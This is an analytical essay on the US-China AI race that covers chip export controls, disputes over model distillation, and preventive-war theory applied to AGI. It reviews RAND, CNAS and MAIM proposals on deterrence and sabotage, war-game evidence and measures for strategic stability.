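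Trade concerns pushed Washington toward looser controls. In late 2025 the two countries made a one-year deal that partly rolled back their trade and technology controls, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Washington suspended a rule that would have automatically extended the restrictions on blacklisted firms to any company at least half owned by them, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) explains. Trump then allowed the H200 sales in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Experts at CNAS warned that this threatened one of America's main advantages in AI. China also had leverage because it had restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many high-technology industries need.

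When the American government complained about copying, it used threats and talks before penalties. In July 2026, Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. According to The Straits Times, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures. By mid-October, Zhou notes, the United States had not blacklisted any Chinese developer of open-weight models for distillation.

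The November rule went further. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that earlier controls covered shipments of chips and servers. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, far fewer than a developer needs to train a frontier model. Exporters also need licences for most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where Kratsios had alleged that Moonshot used Nvidia servers.

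A follower that can't rent chips also gets less from any model it copies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule applies when a company uses remote computing to train models for Chinese customers. But the government's legal authority for the rule is open to question. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover computing services, and had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to widen its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also describes signs of a split inside the government. The department said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The department also rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for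 chips that officials had never enforced.

Diplomacy continued throughout. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet on the September summit, which announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of superintelligence and a channel for handling incidents. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. These measures could reduce the chance that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, but they don't protect American models from theft. Trump ruled out a slowdown and said he wouldn't open up American AI to a country he thought was so far behind.

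Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department released the chip rule. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that chip restrictions would continue, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule and quotes Trump as saying that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. That statement may have lowered the risk of war more than anything the two men said about AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump rejected any global regulation of AI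 in his speech to the wider summit that day.

Copeland's theory predicts roughly this range of policy for a leader whose decline looks shallow and reversible. Most other theories do too, since great powers rarely go to war over trade secrets. A better test is whether American policy hardened as the expected decline got worse, and the record is mixed. Washington approved the H200 sales when Chinese models were close behind, and it tightened the rules in November while the president was still boasting of a long lead. Trade talks, rare earths and disputes between departments explain those shifts at least as well as any estimate of the AI lead.

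The rule is a better test of how a follower reacts to expected decline. Like the American oil embargo of 1941, it cuts a rival off from something it needs, but much less completely. Japan could replace little of the oil it lost, while China makes some advanced chips itself and can apply for licences to use others. China also still has a trade truce with the United States, which lasts until 10 January 2027 according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Data centres already serving Chinese firms above the threshold have until about mid-February to get a licence, so Chinese leaders may have to decide whether to extend the truce before they know how much computing power they are losing.

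## Expert assessments, war games and proposals to strike

Researchers at RAND, which advises the American government, have used the theory of preventive war to ask whether states might fight over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that such a war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Like Copeland, they see more danger from the country that is ahead.

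They build a framework of the variables that make preventive war more or less likely, then apply it to AGI using three scenarios. They assume rapid progress continues and ask what would follow politically, without forecasting whether AGI will arrive. Their low estimate of the risk of war therefore doesn't depend on the technology failing.

### What would make an attack worthwhile

The framework has four main variables, which the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 430*, quotes in full:

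- the characteristics of the expected shift in power
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- how much those strategies would cost
- how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is, including excessive demands the rival might make once it is stronger

The first variable covers how deep, fast and permanent a decline is. The last variable is broader than the fear of attack in Copeland's theory, because it also includes the fear of a peace on bad terms that Fearon describes.

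A rough formula shows how the variables interact. Let q be the probability that power shifts to the rival, h the probability that the rival then attacks or makes intolerable demands, and L the loss if it does. Let e be the share of this danger that an attack would remove, and C the cost of the attack, including any retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile only if:

q·h·L·e > C

In the table, L is 100 and h is 0.5 throughout. All the numbers are invented.

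| Attacker | q | e | Danger removed | Cost | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, before the leader has AGI | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6 | 15 | No |
| Leader with a monopoly on AGI | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20 | 15 | Yes |
| The same leader, if the follower can rebuild quickly | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 | 15 | No |
| The same leader, if nuclear retaliation is likely | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20 | 60 | No |

The first two rows suggest one reason a monopolist might be more likely to attack than a follower. A follower has to decide before anyone has seen AGI work, and it has to strike the more advanced country. A country that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may be able to use it to make an attack more effective. The last two rows suggest that war could still be unlikely, because an attack has to cause more than a short delay and the attacker has to be able to bear the consequences.

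The ranking depends on what kind of advantage AGI brings. According to the passage Clark quotes, attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable first-mover advantage. But a durable advantage should alarm the follower more than the leader, because the follower would be locked out while the leader could stay ahead without fighting. A leader has more to fear if its advantage is enormous but disappears when the rival catches up, as the atomic monopoly did. So the claim about monopolists is most convincing if AGI resembles the bomb in this way, or if the leader needs some years alone with AGI to make its advantage permanent.

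"Low" is also an imprecise way to describe a probability. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over a decade, and a risk of 2% a year to about 18%. Many people would call both annual figures low, but they would justify very different precautions.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the paper, still rates war as unlikely, but it applies the comparison to "preventive attacks" instead of the earlier version's "preventive war". This makes the finding broader and more plausible, because a monopolist that would never risk a war with China might still sabotage a Chinese training run.

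Theft raises q, because a rival that can steal AGI doesn't have to invent it, and lowers e, because hidden copies can survive an attack. A monopolist that expects its AGI to leak may therefore feel more threatened but have less to gain from attacking. The best time for it to attack would be before the theft, when it has the least evidence that a theft is coming.

### What leaders believe

Clark thinks the danger depends mainly on whether national leaders come to believe in powerful AI. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, leaders will feel they have time to catch up, but if AI systems rapidly improve themselves and quickly change the military balance, the pressure to attack grows. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AGI might be could help leaders prepare for it but could also give them a reason to attack.

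The political scientist Karl Mueller makes a similar point in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that stability depends on what decision makers expect of the technology, regardless of what it can do. Even if no AI could make a disarming nuclear strike possible, a government might attack because it feared that its rival was about to have one that could.

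Two other contributors disagree about how to prevent such mistakes. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states are unsure what their rivals can do. She argues that a faster and more transparent race might be safer, because it would give everyone consistent expectations. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous, since competitors cut corners on safety and security to keep up. He also warns that a state that thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent could feel an "imperative to strike first".

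The bargaining models support half of each argument. In Debs and Monteiro's model, peace prevails if the leader can observe the rival's investments, which supports Kreps's case for transparency. In Powell's, large, rapid shifts in power cause war, which supports Brundage's caution about speed. Kreps combines transparency with speed, but governments could have one without the other. A fast, secret race would be the worst case in both models, and competition gives companies and governments reasons to keep secrets.

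Chinese beliefs matter as much as American ones. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers whether China would conclude that an American superintelligence threatened it. The paper argues that China will watch American development closely, that it has the espionage and analytical skill to understand what it sees, and that American security probably isn't good enough to stop it. But the paper also says that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China could therefore know exactly what American developers were doing and still not be alarmed.

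If IAPS is right about espionage, the leaks that shrink an American lead also give China information about American projects, which could raise or lower the risk of war. Chinese spies could calm their government if they found that a project was ordinary, but if they found that it was about to succeed, China would have an earlier warning and more time to attack.

### Why nuclear retaliation still matters

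In the same collection, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. To attack a nuclear rival safely, a state would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons at once, or build a defence that stopped every surviving weapon. Fearon thinks AGI could do neither reliably, because both tasks are extremely complex and nobody could test the plan under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. Even a country with a huge economic and conventional military advantage from AGI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed one.

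The arithmetic of a disarming strike helps explain his confidence. Suppose the defender has 100 mobile launchers, and an AI system gives the attacker a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average one launcher survives, and there is a 63% chance that at least one does. If the attacker's success rate rises to 99.9%, the chance of a survivor is still nearly 10%.

However, the number of launchers would offer little protection if they didn't fail independently. An attacker might find a single flaw, for example in the defender's command network, that disabled every launcher together, so the attack would either succeed or fail completely. Fearon's point about testing is most important here, because an attacker couldn't confirm beforehand that exploiting such a flaw would work. A cautious leader would be unlikely to risk its cities on software it could try only once,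 but a leader that expected certain destruction if it waited might do so.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view of deliberate war by a different argument. They cite Copeland as evidence that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, but doubt that states would do so over AI. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over "ostensibly harmless activity". A data centre that trains a civilian model looks much like one that trains a model for war, so a government would struggle to convince its allies, or its own generals, that the danger justified the risk.

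They still accept that a state might risk nuclear war to avoid a decisive disadvantage, as the United States did over Cuba. That comparison suggests that nuclear weapons prevent planned wars better than they prevent dangerous crises, since Kennedy wanted to avoid a war but his blockade could have started one.

AI could make such a crisis harder to control. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may judge the balance of power differently. Secret cyberattacks could leave a government confident in forces that its enemy had already compromised. Weaker states that were losing ground might also automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Automation would make a disarming strike less attractive but an accident more dangerous.

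Fearon worries more about small groups than about war between great powers. He thinks AGI might help individuals or terrorists make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or undermine a society through mass subversion. The United States and China would then both be worse off if a thief passed a powerful model on to others. This would give them a shared reason to improve security, even though each wants the other's secrets.

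### Threatening whoever pulls ahead

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect the follower to attack the leader. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they published their proposal in 2025. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument has four steps:

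1. A country with a large enough lead in AI would gain a matching lead in military technology and could dominate its rivals.
2. AI development depends on expensive, exposed sites that take a long time to replace, so it is easier to attack than to defend.
3. Rivals will therefore sabotage any aggressive bid for sole dominance, first by secretly spoiling training runs and in the extreme case by striking data centres.
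4. Each country will expect this and hold back.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers. The first three steps of its argument imply sabotage, and only the last implies stability. If only the last step is wrong, the result is a series of attacks.

Copeland's theory and MAIM can both be right, since a leader might attack because its advantage is disappearing, as Copeland argues, and a follower might attack because the leader's advantage is about to become permanent, as MAIM assumes. Theft makes a permanent advantage less likely. It also gives the follower another reason to hold back, because destroying a training run would destroy a model that its spies might later copy.

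In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first, in response to research that it has to detect and interpret.

Errors would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 5% of large training runs are real bids for dominance, and an intelligence service identifies 90% of those but also raises a false alarm over 10% of ordinary runs. Only about a third of its alarms would be real, and a government that acted on all of them would mostly sabotage ordinary projects. A government that waited for more evidence might act too late. The government might also worry that the leader's improving AI would soon strengthen the leader's cyber defences, which would be a reason to attack while sabotage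 still worked.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* opposes having great powers enforce controls on AI by threatening to attack each other, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. The objection is strongest if leaders overestimate what AI can do, because a policy of sabotage would then create a conflict over an advantage that never arrives. It is weaker if the danger is as great as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think, because states may then resort to sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and clear warnings about what would provoke it could prevent some accidents.

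Mutual sabotage can also be rational for both sides. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game, and in the single-round version both states sabotage each other. Suppose, for illustration, that each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Each state gains 1 by choosing sabotage, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3.

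Restraint becomes possible if the rivalry continues. Let w be the probability that there is another round, and d the probability that the victim discovers the sabotage and abandons restraint for good. A secret saboteur gains 1 each round until its rival finds out, and then loses 2 each round. Restraint is worthwhile if:

2wd ≥ 1 − w

If w is 0.9, states have to discover sabotage only about 6% of the time, and if w is 0.5, half the time. If w is below a third, even certain discovery isn't enough. Leaders who think AGI will soon settle the contest for good are in effect assuming a low w, and have less reason to protect a relationship they expect to end.

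Root adds dangers that build up as the race goes on, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to other actors, and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation. In the example, suppose these dangers cut a state's payoff from sabotaging its rival and racing on alone from 4 to 2.5. The state then prefers mutual restraint. But it will still sabotage its rival if it expects the rival to sabotage it, so the two governments need some trust as well as a shared danger.

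### Preparing to strike or steal

In August 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*, which discusses attack in more practical terms. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, wrote the paper to consider what the United States should do if AGI is imminent or already exists. He divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. Stokes warns that the phases may blur together, because AGI might not arrive at a single moment or in a way that outsiders can observe.

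Two of his recommendations address the possibility that China gets ahead. He wants the government to hold an exercise on when and how to block a Chinese AGI project, and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. His other recommendations include diplomatic channels with China and allies, better tracking of progress towards AGI, and measures to keep American resources from helping Chinese developers.

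Elsewhere in the report, he suggests that a state that has fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack (quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*). He thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls the final option, missiles and bombs, the most dangerous, but says the government should consider striking the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, possibly before China has finished developing it. Agencies would have to work out which sites to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of escalation.

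TechRadar overstates Stokes's position when it treats this as advice to bomb China and says that the report suggests AGI is inevitable. He makes no technical judgement about whether AGI will emerge, and in his summary he recommends testing the decision in an exercise. But once a government has chosen targets and weapons for a strike, the strike is easier to order in a crisis, and China has to assume that the plans exist.

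TechRadar asks how the United States would verify that China had AGI, and whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, compares talk of striking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It warns that the global digital order will collapse if governments can label any supercomputer, chip plant or power grid a strategic threat. The newspaper has an interest in presenting American policy as aggressive, and it describes a think tank's paper as close to official policy. Its point about infrastructure is still serious, because most data centres also serve hospitals, banks and ordinary businesses.

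Stokes's own analysis also supports caution, because he argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate its rivals. It would have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost. He lists five ways AGI could change the balance of power, and one of them, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, could weaken the country that built it. He also finds that AGI is the overriding goal in Silicon Valley but not yet in China's AI community, where it might never be. If a Chinese AGI would take years to change the balance, the United States would have time to copy it or build its own before having to consider a strike.

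His proposal for theft could make a strike less likely, because a government that expects to copy its rival's system can accept falling behind for a while, as China can today. But preparations for theft and bombing interfere with each other. If China expects air strikes, it will probably hide its most important models and spread them over several sites, making them harder for American spies to find.

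In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. This shows that a state at war will treat commercial data centres as targets. It is much weaker evidence that a state at peace would start a war to destroy one, especially if it belonged to a nuclear-armed state.

### What games and surveys can show

RAND has explored similar decisions in a series of "day after" exercises called *Infinite Potential*. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues report on one set of these, built around a robot insurgency. Participants act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who prepare decisions for the president. They respond to a crisis as a group, so the organisers can see which options they raise, which facts they ask for and where they disagree.

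RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on another scenario, "Two Moonshots", is closer to the problem of a disappearing lead. In that scenario, an American company asked for government support, and the players considered what would happen if China reached AGI first. They often favoured investing more capital and relaxing energy regulations, and looked for ways to give AI laboratories access to sensitive or classified data. They also debated exactly how a Chinese success would threaten American security, and wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage.

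That last request is useful evidence that the players didn't assume the country in second place would stay there. They wanted to know how long its disadvantage would last before deciding how much it mattered. Their preference for building faster is weaker evidence of restraint, because the scenario began with a company asking for help. A scenario that began with intelligence about a vulnerable Chinese data centre might have led to a different discussion.

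The facilitators of another game, Intelligence Rising, reported from 43 sessions over four years that races between AI developers were destabilising and that cybersecurity was critical. Players often made international agreements but then had trouble keeping them. This fits the commitment problem, although the game's designers chose the rules that made agreements hard to enforce.

The political scientist Reid Pauly studied war games that American officials and officers played between 1958 and 1972, and found that the players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. This result is more persuasive than one from students because the players were the kind of people who would have advised a president in a real crisis. But they knew that nobody would die and that the game would soon end, so they may have been bolder than they would be in reality. Or they may have behaved more responsibly because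 colleagues were watching.

War games are better for finding overlooked problems than for estimating probabilities. If ten teams play a scenario and none of them attacks, the true rate of attack could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate all ten teams would hold back about 5% of the time. In practice the uncertainty is greater, because all ten teams receive the same briefing and often come from the same professional circles. American participants also have to guess how Chinese leaders would think.

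Surveys can reach more people and vary one fact at a time. In a survey experiment that Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks published in 2013, American and British respondents considered a strike on a country developing nuclear weapons. Support was more than ten percentage points lower when the country was a democracy. If the same holds for AI, American voters would restrain their government less in a dispute with China than in one with an ally. The finding also suggests that Schweller's claim about democracies depends partly on who the rival is.

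Such answers may not apply well to AGI. Most people understand roughly what a nuclear weapon does, but respondents to a survey about AGI would imagine very different things. Leaders can also change public opinion during a crisis, and a government that chooses secret sabotage doesn't need to ask the public first.

Burdette and Demelash can explain how each variable changes the risk, but they can't check their estimate against past cases because no country has ever had a monopoly on AGI. Other analysts draw on much the same history of preventive war and still disagree widely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, for example, are among those who expect sabotage. The analysts disagree mostly about how large and lasting an AI advantage would be. Evidence about how quickly armies and economies benefit from better models would help resolve this, but more war games or surveys wouldn't settle it.

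### Lowering the motive

Several proposals aim to make an attack less tempting, whoever is ahead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, borrow an idea from the Cold War. If a nuclear force can ride out a first strike and still retaliate, its owner doesn't need to fire early in a crisis. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

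One part of the strategy, a resilient AI industry, gives a rival less to gain from attacking it. In the earlier formula, a monopolist no longer attacked when the share of the danger it could remove fell from 0.5 to 0.2. The other part, countermeasures, makes the United States less likely to attack, because it would have less to fear from falling behind. In Copeland's terms, countermeasures make the decline shallower. In the earlier survival calculation, a leader might fight now if its chance of surviving a late attack was 20%, but never if it was 40%.

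This would be particularly useful to a leader whose models leak. Better security is meant to preserve the lead, but it may fail against a capable state. A country that can live with a rival whose models are equally good is safer even if every theft succeeds.

Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. But if a developer keeps its newest weights at ten sites instead of one, a thief has more places to steal them from. This resilience also conflicts with MAIM, which works only if data centres remain easy to attack. Some countermeasures could also alarm the other side. If the United States built missile defences good enough to stop a Chinese attack, China might fear it could no longer retaliate.

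Mueller's essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues treats resilience as one of several options. A state can make attacks unlikely to succeed, threaten to punish the attacker, or offer its rival something that makes peace more attractive. Punishment is the least reliable option against sabotage, because a state can't credibly threaten retaliation if it may never find out who was responsible. That is more likely with a cyberattack or an assassination than with a missile strike, whose source would be obvious.

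The rewards Mueller mentions include transparency and agreements to share technology. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think conventional arms control is a poor fit for AI, because civilian and military uses are so closely connected that inspectors would have to see both economic and military secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems easy to tell apart from civilian ones, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies would have a commercial reason to join if governments paid more for compliant products or excluded others from the market. This could make some weapons easier to monitor, but it would do less to reassure a country that feared its rival's economic growth, or feared that a civilian model could be put to military use overnight.

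*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends demonstrated restraint, but this faces the commitment problem. A leader can refrain from sabotage today but can't bind itself to refrain once it has AGI. Sharing technology is more convincing because the leader gives up some of its future advantage and can't take back a model that its rival has already copied. Sharing would also give the follower some of what it now gets by theft, with less uncertainty about future supply.

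The American government seems unlikely to offer this, since Trump has ruled out opening up American AI to China. Offering older models would concede less, since an eight-month-old model would give away very little if Chinese developers trail by about seven months. For the same reason, the offer would reassure Chinese leaders only if they expected to fall further behind without it and trusted the United States to keep offering newer models as the old ones went out of date.
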